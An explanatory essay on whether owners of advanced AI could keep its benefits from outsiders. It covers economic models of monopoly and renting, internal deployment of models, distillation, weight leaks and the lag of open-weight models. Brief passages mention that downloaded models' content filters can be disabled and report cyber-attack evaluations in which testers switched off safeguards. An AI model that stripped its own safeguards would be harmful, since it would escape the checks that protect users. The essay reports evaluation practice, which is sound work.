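# Can concentrated ownership of advanced AI keep transformative technologies from broad access?

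## What does it mean to own a technology and keep others from using it?

Ownership of advanced artificial intelligence is concentrated when a few people or organisations hold the legal rights to the most capable systems and the hardware that runs them. Some writers on AI fear that these owners could use their AI to invent other powerful technologies and then keep them all from outsiders. Economic power is still fairly spread out. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out that no company earns as much as 1 percent of world output. 80,000 Hours still ranks the danger among the world's most pressing problems, though it admits high uncertainty about its scope.

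### Three technologies

Frontier AI models, the most capable at a given time, can already write software and work through long tasks on a computer. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. AI that could do every job is still hypothetical, and forecasts of it depend heavily on how the question is worded. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but didn't give the automation of all occupations the same chance until 2116.

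Nanomanufacturing would make products by placing atoms or molecules precisely. Living cells do something like it when they assemble proteins, and physicists have pushed single atoms across a surface with the tip of a scanning microscope. The machine that matters for access is a nanofactory, which would take in simple chemicals and a digital design and produce finished goods. Nobody has built one, and scientists have disputed whether anybody could.

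The virtual reality headsets on sale today show pictures, play sound and track the wearer's movements, but they convey little touch and, in ordinary use, no taste or smell. High-quality virtual reality is not yet available. It would simulate surroundings well enough to replace many real goods and experiences, such as a large house or a holiday.

A conjecture about AI connects the three. 80,000 Hours suggests that a developer with even a temporary monopoly on the best AI could use it to design and build powerful new technologies. The AI's owner might then also own the resulting nanofactory designs and virtual worlds.

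### Ownership, access and control

Ownership is the legal right to a technology's assets (weights, chips, designs, factories) and to the income from them. Access is the ability to use the technology, on whatever terms the owner sets. Control is the practical power to decide what the technology does, who may use it, and when to switch it off.

People can have access to a technology without controlling it. For example, a subscriber who pays Anthropic a monthly fee can use Claude, the AI model it develops, but the model stays on computers that the subscriber doesn't control, and Anthropic can meter, limit or end the subscriber's use.

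A small shareholder owns part of the company but, like a subscriber, does not control it. Anthropic's stock began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026 after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Each ordinary share carries a small part of the company's value and one vote. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, ordinary shares together hold 49.9 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, and a single special share, held by a company of seven co-founders, carries the other 50.1 percent. Any four of the seven can decide how to vote that share, Protos notes in *Anthropic IPO Live*.

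The founders' special share also gives them control without economic rights, as NDTV Profit explains in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The founders own ordinary shares too, but their voting majority does not depend on those. The share that belongs to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees who can elect and remove a majority of the board, also carries no economic rights. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, contrasts the group of seven with SpaceX, whose public offering concentrated power in Elon Musk alone.

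Some proposals would give every citizen a stake in AI. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on AI and capitalism, argues that such shares are "just pieces of paper" if a handful of people decide who may use the machines. This goes too far for present-day companies, since a shareholder can sue and a court can enforce the judgment, but it becomes plausible if the owners' AI is strong enough for them to ignore the court. The essay instead proposes giving citizens a literal share of control, such as a piece of a cryptographic key that every order to the AI would require.

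Research on natural resources has long distinguished between a right and an ability. Ribot and Peluso (2003), in *A Theory of Access*, defined property as the right to benefit from things and access as the ability to benefit from them. *Access revisited* explains that, on their account, property is only one set of factors among many that determine who benefits. Their definition of access is broader than the one above, which covers only use, because it includes people who benefit from a technology without using it, such as a patient who takes a drug that an AI designed.

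### Which parts an owner can fence off

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* sets out the four combinations. Food is rival and excludable, which makes it a private good. A film in a cinema is excludable but non-rival until the seats run out, which makes it a club good. Fish stocks are rival, but it is hard to keep people from fishing them. National defence is neither rival nor excludable, and economists use the term "public good" only for goods like this.

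Technology is awkward to own because its most valuable part is usually non-rival. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive. With one factory and 100 workers, the firm makes 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If output is F(A, X), where A is the design and X is all the rival inputs, then F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X).

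The equation implies that if competition forces the firm to sell each drive for what one more drive costs to make, revenue will cover the factory and the wages but leave nothing to pay for the 10,000 hours. A profit-seeking firm will therefore pay for a design only if it can at least partly exclude others from using it. Any technology that private firms develop for profit involves some exclusion, and the fear about AI concerns how complete that exclusion could become and how long it could last.

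The table places six parts of the three technologies on the economists' grid. The entries for nanomanufacturing and high-quality virtual worlds are necessarily guesses.

| Part | Rival? | What makes it excludable | What would weaken the exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No; a copy costs almost nothing | Secrecy, computer security, licences | A leak, or publication |
| Compute (chips, data centres, electricity) | Yes | Physical possession | New suppliers |
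| Nanofactory design | No | Secrecy, patents, encryption | A leak, or independent invention |
| Nanofactory feedstock | Yes | Possession of the supply | A recipe that uses common chemicals |
| Virtual world | No, until the servers are full | Accounts and encryption | A competing world |
| Headset | Yes | Ordinary property; software locks | Other manufacturers |

Each non-rival part in the table is useless without a rival one. Weights need compute, a design needs feedstock, and a virtual world needs a headset. So an owner can lose the secret and still keep many people out. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) found that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta had published for anyone to download, took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips. At early 2025 prices of roughly $25,000 each, eight chips cost about $200,000, not including servers. But they also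 found that small models trained to imitate a larger one ran on a personal computer.

Whether a good is excludable can also change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody could easily stop a household from tuning in to a radio broadcast until digital technology made it possible. Cars are excludable partly because locks are cheap and the police pursue thieves. Whether model weights are excludable likewise depends on current security and law.

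### Means of exclusion and degrees of access

An owner has five main ways to keep outsiders from using a technology: secrecy, price, law, technical locks and a hold on scarce inputs.

Secrecy is the most complete way to keep others from using a technology, while it lasts. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes an extreme case in which only a select group inside the developer knows that a finished system exists. But a secret is hard to restore once it gets out. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them within 12 days.

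A high price excludes people without the owner having to choose whom to exclude, but it works only as long as nobody sells something comparable for less. In early 2025 figures that Solaiman and colleagues collected, OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens (fragments of words) of GPT-4 output, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek charged $1.10 for the same amount from its leading model.

Patents, copyright and licence terms let an owner keep others from using a technology even when it is easy to copy, because the state enforces them through its courts and police. This makes the owner dependent on the government, which can also withdraw the protection or order the owner to share.

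Technical locks include encryption, passwords, usage limits and filters that block certain requests. They work best on machines the owner keeps. Someone who has downloaded a model can wear down or disable its content filters, as Solaiman notes, while a customer of a hosted service has to get around them from outside.

A shortage of inputs can keep outsiders from using a technology even when the other barriers are gone. An outsider may have an AI model's weights, a licence and the necessary skill, and still lack the chips to run it.

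These tools let an owner grant partial access as well as full access or none. Solaiman lists six levels of release: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, programmable access, downloadable, and fully open. Four degrees of access matter most for who ends up with what.

Outsiders get the most control over a model when its weights are published. They can run it on hardware they own or rent, alter it, and keep using the same version for as long as they like. The developer has no practical way to take it back.

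With full hosted access, a customer uses the owner's best model at its full ability, on the owner's computers. The customer may get the same answers as someone who has the weights, but only for as long as the owner allows it. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, recommended a version of this arrangement, which he called "structured access". As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, the developer offers capabilities through an interface and can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke permission. These powers make the arrangement attractive for safety, but they also leave control with the owner.

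With limited hosted access, most users get a weaker model, or the best model with some abilities blocked, while chosen customers may get the full version. 80,000 Hours imagines a future in which people with connections to the leading AI companies use the most advanced tools and most citizens have only limited consumer versions. It adds that companies already use some models without releasing them to the public.

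At the lowest level of access, outsiders receive only the products. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) gives the example of a company that runs a language model inside its search engine but never offers the model itself. Outsiders might similarly get medicines, nanomanufactured goods or an evening in a virtual world without being able to use the technology itself for their own purposes. Much of the disagreement about "broad access" arises because people have different levels in mind. Some would be satisfied with cheap goods for everyone, while others would call that exclusion.

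### Four claims inside one fear

Pessimists argue that a small group could come to own machines that do nearly all useful work, and would then no longer need other people as workers or customers, or need their consent. In one version of this argument, 10,000 owners trade only among themselves. Strikes, votes and competition would lose their power to constrain the owners, and the arrangement might last indefinitely.

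Optimists expect owners to compete for customers and copy one another until the technology is cheap. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims this happens to technologies that work well. Voters, courts and rival firms would resist anyone who tried to hold everything back, and perhaps no developer will ever get far enough ahead to try.

The pessimist's picture bundles together four claims, and each can be false while the others are true.

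1. The owners can exclude outsiders. This fails if outsiders can copy the technology, build their own or get hold of the inputs.
2. The owners want to exclude them. This fails if selling pays better, or if the owners simply prefer a world in which other people do well.
3. The owners hold together. This fails as soon as one of them with a good enough product breaks ranks and sells it.
4. Exclusion, or private control by itself, makes the owners' power last. This fails if voters, courts or newcomers can still remove them.

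A group needs ability, will and unity together to exclude others for long, which is less likely than having any one of them. If each had an independent 70 percent chance, the chance of having all three would be 34 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). But the three are not independent. If AI that improves AI gave one developer a long lead, a possibility that 80,000 Hours takes seriously, outsiders would find it harder to catch up, and the leader would have no partners who could give others access.

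The claim about lasting power also doesn't depend on whether anyone withholds a product. Power becomes entrenched when the people who hold it can use it to keep it. This can happen with an elite, meaning the people with the most influence over firms, the state, the military or public opinion. A company could sell its best model to the whole world at a low price and still decide which requests the model refuses and which customers lose their accounts.

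## Do owners gain more by selling the technology or by keeping it?

An owner who can keep outsiders from using a technology may still prefer to sell it to them. As long as outsiders have money, the owner gives up income with everyone it turns away, so it needs a reason to do so. (People with nothing to spend are a harder case, because turning them away costs the owner nothing.)

### What a monopolist would charge

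Suppose an owner has no competitors, and 100 people might buy a monthly subscription to its AI model. The most eager would pay almost $100, the next about $99, and so on down to almost nothing. Economists write this demand as P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number of subscriptions and P is the highest price at which the owner can sell that many. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that serving an extra customer costs the owner nothing.

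The owner earns P × Q = (100 − Q) × Q, which is largest when Q = 50. It therefore charges $50, sells 50 subscriptions and earns $2,500 a month. At $40 or $60 it would earn only $2,400. The other 50 people go without, although serving them would cost the owner nothing and the subscriptions would be worth a total of $1,250 a month to them.

So an ordinary monopoly shuts out half of the people who would pay something, but it still sells to the rest, because an owner who kept the technology secret and refused everybody would earn nothing. The people it shuts out aren't necessarily those who need the technology least. A rural clinic might do more good with an AI model than a bank would, but be unable to afford the $50.

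The owner can earn more by charging different customers different prices, which is called price discrimination. With two prices, it would charge about $67 to the third of customers who value the model most and about $33 to the middle third. It would then earn about $3,333 and serve 67 people instead of 50. With n prices, it can serve a share n/(n + 1) of the customers and earn 5,000 × n/(n + 1) dollars. As n grows, the price each customer pays approaches what the subscription is worth to them. In the limit, everyone has access, but the owner takes the whole $5,000 and the customers are no better off than if the model didn't exist.

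The owner must stop customers who would pay $67 from buying at $33. One way is to make the cheaper version worse, for instance with usage limits or a weaker model. The profit motive can therefore lead an owner to offer most people only limited hosted access, even if it doesn't want to hold anyone back.

Price discrimination doesn't always widen access. If an owner sells to a rich country and a poor country at a single price, switching to separate prices may raise sales in the poor country by only as much as it reduces sales in the rich one.

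### Selling outright or renting

A monopolist that sells something durable has to compete with its own future sales. Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, imagined one person who owned all the land in the United States. After selling some at the monopoly price, the owner could earn more by selling the rest at a lower price. As VoxEU explains, buyers who foresee the lower price have little reason to pay the higher one.

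Suppose the 100 customers each want a permanent copy of the AI model instead of a subscription, and value it at anything from $100 down to nothing. After selling 50 copies at $50, the owner could sell 25 more at $25, then keep cutting the price to $12.50 and below. A customer who would pay $60 will therefore wait. Coase conjectured that if the owner can cut its price quickly enough, even the opening price will be close to the cost of production, which is zero here. The owner would then earn almost nothing, and everyone would have access.

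This conclusion is fragile. In *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture*, McAfee and Wiseman (2008) added a small cost of capacity, such as the cost of hiring agents to sell the land. Once few buyers remain, adding capacity to serve them faster is no longer profitable. Buyers therefore expect prices to fall slowly, and the keenest pay more to have the product early. However small the cost of capacity, the seller keeps at least 29.8 percent of the full monopoly profit, or about $745 of the $2,500. A company that sells headsets would face such a cost because it has to pay for a factory. But the seller still eventually sells to everybody, so the cost of capacity only delays broad access.

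Renting avoids the problem because the owner keeps every copy. A seller who has already collected $50 for a copy loses nothing when that copy falls in value, but an owner who cuts the rent loses income from every copy it rents out. It can therefore keep charging $50 month after month, and customers gain nothing by waiting. EconPort (2006), a teaching site for economics, states that in general a monopolist earns less by selling a durable good than by renting it out.

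An AI developer that hosts its model is renting it out rather than selling it, so it avoids a pressure that would push a seller's price down even without rivals. Renting does not protect it from other companies that rent out something similar.

### How much innovators have kept

If history is a guide, a company that sells a new technology gives most of the benefit to other people. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that, after the Second World War, innovators in American business kept only about 2.2 percent of the gains from their innovations. The National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) explains his method.

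An innovation that cuts costs can lower prices for customers or raise profits. Nordhaus counted only the profit above a normal return on investment and risk as the innovators' share. His model uses the productivity growth that comes from innovation, the fraction of the gain that innovators capture in the first year, and the rate at which their extra profit fades. He put the fraction at 7 percent and the rate at 20 percent a year. The extra profit fades because patents expire, rivals imitate the product and better products appear. Customers continue to benefit, so innovators' share of the total gain is much smaller than 7 percent.

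Nordhaus used his estimate to question the stock-market boom of the late 1990s. The value of "new economy" companies had risen by about $6 trillion, which would have made sense if innovators could keep 90 percent of the gains. By his figures, innovators could expect only about $400 billion.

The same calculation can be applied to OpenAI, which was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If that value consisted entirely of above-normal profits, and OpenAI kept 2.2 percent of the gains from its work, those gains would have to be worth about $57 trillion. Either investors expect gains on that scale, or they expect OpenAI to keep much more than the usual share.

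Owners of advanced AI could keep a larger share of its benefits than Nordhaus's estimate implies. His figure is an average across industries that differ widely. Weather forecasters keep almost none of the benefit of better forecasts because the knowledge is public, while drug companies with strong patents may keep a large fraction. The estimate also comes from an economy in which most innovators faced imitators, so it can't be used to predict what an owner would keep if nobody could catch up.

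The 2.2 percent figure also suggests a reason to keep a technology in-house. An owner that collects only a small share of the benefit when customers use its AI might collect nearly all of it by using the AI itself.

### When keeping pays better

Let R be the profit from selling a technology, and let L be the value of the advantage the owner loses once others can use the technology. The owner gains more by withholding it if L > R.

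In an invented example, an owner has two AI systems, one that prepares tax returns and one that does AI research. Each would bring in $2.5 billion a year in sales. Selling the tax system would barely help the owner's competitors, but selling the research system would help them build better models and might halve a lead worth $6 billion a year to the owner. The table shows these figures in billions of dollars a year and adds the option of selling a weaker version of the research system.

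| What the owner sells | Profit from sales (R) | Advantage lost (L) | Gain compared with keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax system | 2.5 | 0.1 | +2.4 |
| Research system, full version | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Research system, weaker version | 1.5 | 0.2 | +1.3 |

The owner sells the tax system. It gains more by keeping the research system than by selling the full version, but it gains the most by selling the weaker version, which gives outsiders something useful while the owner stays ahead.

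A chip that is answering customers' questions can't also run the owner's experiments. If K is the value of the research that customers displace, the owner withholds when L + K > R. The owner might then withhold even the tax system if the same chips could produce research worth $2.5 billion. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a researcher who guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries.

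K shrinks if the owner can buy more compute, because a customer who pays enough to cover the cost of a second chip doesn't displace any research. K is therefore large mainly when chips or electricity are scarce, and the owner may then ration access without intending to exclude anyone.

Keeping everything in-house is difficult mainly because the owner can't do everything well. Another researcher in the same interviews saw "vast incentives" for laboratories to trade with the rest of the world, because they know so much less about every field other than AI. A laboratory that wanted all the profit from AI in mining would have to become a mining company. This objection seems strong for now, but it would weaken if AI could supply the missing expertise, although the laboratory would still need a mine.

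An owner can also sell the technology to some outsiders and withhold it from others. Many AI developers sell both a model and products built on it, such as coding assistants, so some of their customers are also their competitors. *The Inference Bottleneck*, a formal model published in April 2026, examines when such a company profits by giving rival product-makers worse access without raising the price. It assumes one dominant provider, but three major providers were selling to businesses that month, so a customer who got poor service from one could try the others.

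### What the laboratories have done

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, collected public examples of models that developers used in-house before selling them, or instead of selling them:

- OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.
- OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 but kept it inside the company until early 2024.
- An Anthropic employee said that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released six months later.
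- Meta used TestGen-LLM, a tool that writes software tests, only on its own platforms, Facebook and Instagram.

This is thin evidence that companies prefer to keep the technology for commercial reasons. OpenAI said it spent the six months before releasing GPT-4 on safety research, risk assessment and further development. Meta may never have thought it could make money selling software tests. Stix and colleagues themselves call the public evidence limited, since companies disclose little about what they run internally.

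Their argument about the future is stronger. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive workers a laboratory has. If a laboratory could go from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions by running AI systems, its progress might accelerate so much that the income from selling access would be small by comparison. The first laboratory to do this would also have the most to lose by letting competitors use the same system. In the condition above, L and K would both rise sharply while R stayed the same.

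Many AI researchers find this plausible. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep models that could do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. The rest expected something in between or thought it would depend on the company or the government. Twelve of the 25 mentioned the fear of helping competitors, and ten mentioned the shortage of compute. One predicted the arrangement in the third row of the table, in which a laboratory trains a large model, never releases it, and sells cheaper models made from it by distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

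These interviews are weak evidence of what researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues deliberately recruited people who had written about AI that improves AI, and 25 of the 182 they invited accepted. They also used Claude to classify the answers.

Events since then have not settled the question. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Anthropic also sells Claude, so the public has access to a model that helps with AI research. But a model that helps with research is far less capable than one that automates it, and Anthropic could be using a stronger version internally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's decision on whether to sell that system at full strength would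 be a much better test.

AI laboratories would give up substantial revenue by withholding their technology. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic reported about $17 billion, though the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

Estimates of OpenAI's annualized revenue have varied. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports a figure of about $50 billion that hadn't changed in two months. The lower figure is closer to the $40 billion a year implied by quarterly revenue of $10 billion.

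OpenAI spends much more than it earns. It expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and to triple its revenue to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. That implies revenue of about $35 billion in 2026. If OpenAI sold nothing that year and otherwise spent the same, it would burn about $80 billion, less whatever it saved by not serving customers. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that "holding a model back is expensive" for this reason. Laboratories have to raise billions every year, and investors want to see revenue growing.

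The pressure to sell for revenue could ease. Anthropic's stock offering brought in nearly five times its third-quarter revenue, and a company with that much cash can afford to wait before releasing a model. Some investors will even fund a long wait. Safe Superintelligence, a company announced in 2024, said its only product would be a safe superintelligence, and Stix and colleagues infer that it will probably keep every earlier system to itself. A laboratory that needs revenue can also keep its best model to itself if a weaker one sells well enough.

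### How competition changes the calculation

How well a weaker model sells depends on what competitors offer. If outsiders can rent an equally good model elsewhere, a developer that withholds its own protects very little and loses the sales. For the research system in the table, L might fall from $3 billion to $0.1 billion. The developer would then sell the full version even if competition also cut R to $0.5 billion. Withholding protects much more when a developer has a long lead or when rivals agree to hold back together.

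The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery in 2026 partly to new models and aggressive price cuts, which developers offer when they expect customers to leave. 80,000 Hours thinks strong commercial competition would keep giving consumers smarter models, but warns that access to the best ones could become very limited if competition weakened.

Some developers publish their model weights for free. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) explains this as a trade-off between immediate revenue from selling access and faster technological progress from outsiders' improvements. The study found that research activity rose significantly after Meta released its model LLaMA. Companies that earn their money elsewhere can afford to give up revenue from selling access, and the study estimated that, other things being equal, big technology companies were 20 percent more likely than other for-profit organisations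 to publish a model.

Publishing can also hurt a competitor, because a free model can turn the competitor's paid product into a commodity (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). The paper predicts, however, that companies that make their money from hosting will tend to restrict access too much, because they keep the subscription revenue, the usage data and the users' dependence, while outsiders bear most of the harm from going without. Openness can also help a competitor. In an economic model by Xu, Wang and colleagues (*The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2025), it makes the developer's own AI model cheaper to adapt but can make a later competitor's easier to use as well.

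The market still looks competitive if judged by the number of developers. Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, puts frontier developers at about 490 in 2025, roughly the score of 20 firms of equal size. But the score doesn't measure how far the best model is ahead of the others, which L depends on.

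The same study finds more concentration elsewhere. Three companies hold 63 percent of the cloud market, so developers without data centres have few providers to rent from. When the study groups frontier models by country instead of by developer, the concentration score rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, because the United States and China make most of them.

Competition among developers may not last. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) describes fierce competition among the leading firms, but also economies of scale that could leave only a few of them. Training a frontier model is a huge fixed cost, while each extra answer is cheap, so the firm with the most customers can have the lowest cost per customer. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, cites an estimate of $650 million for training Google's Gemini, with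 the cost of the most advanced models doubling every six months. At that rate, training a model would cost more than $40 billion after three years.

Korinek and Vipra propose that if AI becomes an essential service like electricity, the law should forbid a monopoly provider from choosing arbitrarily who has access. Such a rule would help a customer that the provider refuses to serve because the customer competes with the provider's products. It would not affect a laboratory that keeps its best model entirely in-house, because that laboratory treats all outsiders alike.

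## Can outsiders copy what the owners have?

A laboratory that keeps its best model in-house can still lose its lead if outsiders build something as good. AI ability spreads by six main routes: independent rediscovery, published research, staff who change employer, distillation, theft of model weights, and open-weight release, in which a developer lets anyone download the weights. The owner has a lot of control over distillation, since outsiders can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. It has the least control over rediscovery, which requires nothing from the owner.

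### Rediscovery, papers and departing staff

Outsiders who try to match a frontier model usually have much less compute than the leader. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimates in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that many Chinese and open-weight developers have about a tenth as much. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. To catch up by copying alone, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to cut the compute it needs by about 90%, in ways that didn't help the leader as much.

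Reproducing a technology is easier than inventing it because the second developer already knows it can be done. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several other laboratories built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, DeepSeek's R1, took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

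A developer following the leader still has to find out which ideas work and then complete a training run that might take three months, while the leader keeps improving its own models. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy the leaders' methods.

Published research lets outsiders skip some of those experiments, but the leaders read it too. Some ideas help the leaders more because they save more computing power in larger training runs, as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, does. Leaders can also stop publishing their own research.

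Researchers who change employers bring unpublished knowledge with them. Some have left OpenAI for smaller rivals such as Mistral AI, but others, especially university researchers, move to the leading companies for higher pay. Epoch AI puts a junior research scientist's salary at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Researchers who leave for a poorer laboratory also lose access to their former employer's chips.

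### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is the most promising shortcut for a developer with little compute, because the leader has already developed the ability and sells access to it. DeepSeek tested distillation with R1, which uses 37 billion parameters, or weights, at a time and scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent.

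Distilling a model, or training another model on its outputs, takes a modest amount of text. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its interactions with Claude. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of distilling Claude.

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broadly similar ability several-fold. A threefold saving would shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage to about 3.3-fold. Epoch AI admits that the evidence is patchy, since one experiment measured savings in training data and another in model size. Distilled models can also look better on benchmarks than they are in general use. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to train its model by trial and error, which takes additional compute.

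Owners can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding a model's reasoning steps. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and that DeepSeek was reportedly having trouble because of such measures. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation. The surest defence is to withhold the best model from customers, which means giving up the revenue it would bring in.

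### Theft and open-weight release

A thief who copies a model's weights gets its abilities without paying for the training. Computer security and limits on employee access to the weights make theft harder, but a single failure may be enough. In March 2023 somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how common theft is, because neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce it. A stolen model falls behind as the owner trains newer versions, and running it still takes a data centre.

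Open-weight release gives outsiders the same file lawfully. It requires only one capable developer willing to publish, but developers change their minds. In 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta seemed to be backing away from that strategy, though it apparently planned to release open versions of its next models "eventually". Alibaba also showed signs of turning towards closed releases, while Baidu had abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek published R1. Governments can also restrict publication.

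### How far behind the open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimated that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, based on an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day, the researchers found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, and measured the time since then.

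The "not significantly better" standard favors open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached five months earlier.

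Even six months may be too low an estimate of the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers can't tune their models to, and the index leaves out closed models that lack enough public results. If a laboratory uses a model in-house for six months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, outsiders who match it four months after release are ten months behind.

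In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute measured a similar lag in computer security. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The institute also had the models attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that task, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

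The resulting range of four to seven months is narrower than the six to ten that AISI had found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network attack as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Other estimates for 2026 are scattered around these:

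- In April the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.
- In October Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of computer security tests.
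- On 3 December Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

Tom's Hardware expects Chinese models' lag to grow to as much as nine months as their developers lose access to chips and to other companies' outputs. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't yet fit that forecast.

There is no steady trend in these numbers. The lag grew slightly on Epoch AI's index, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, but shrank on AISI's tests. Individual cases vary more. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* recounts that the open-weight model Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4, but R1, the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, came only four months after a preview of o1.

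### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 combines several of these routes. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. It also published a 47-page technical report, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes the accompanying software, including tools for running AI agents at scale. Other developers could therefore learn from Moonshot's methods as well as use its model.

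On Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 came close to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and beat them on a few tests. It lagged further behind in an independent test by CAISI (2026) and AISI, which used 41 weaknesses in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. Those models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 did so in none.

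The gap was smaller on AISI's simulated corporate network. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. These tests were preliminary, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the testers did.

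In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged the model to be at least four months behind the frontier, and probably six. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 did well on popular benchmarks but much worse on computer security and mathematics. White House officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. Moonshot had not publicly responded when it released the weights. The weak results in two fields can't establish whether Moonshot distilled Fable, because a developer that trained mainly for other tasks would get them too.

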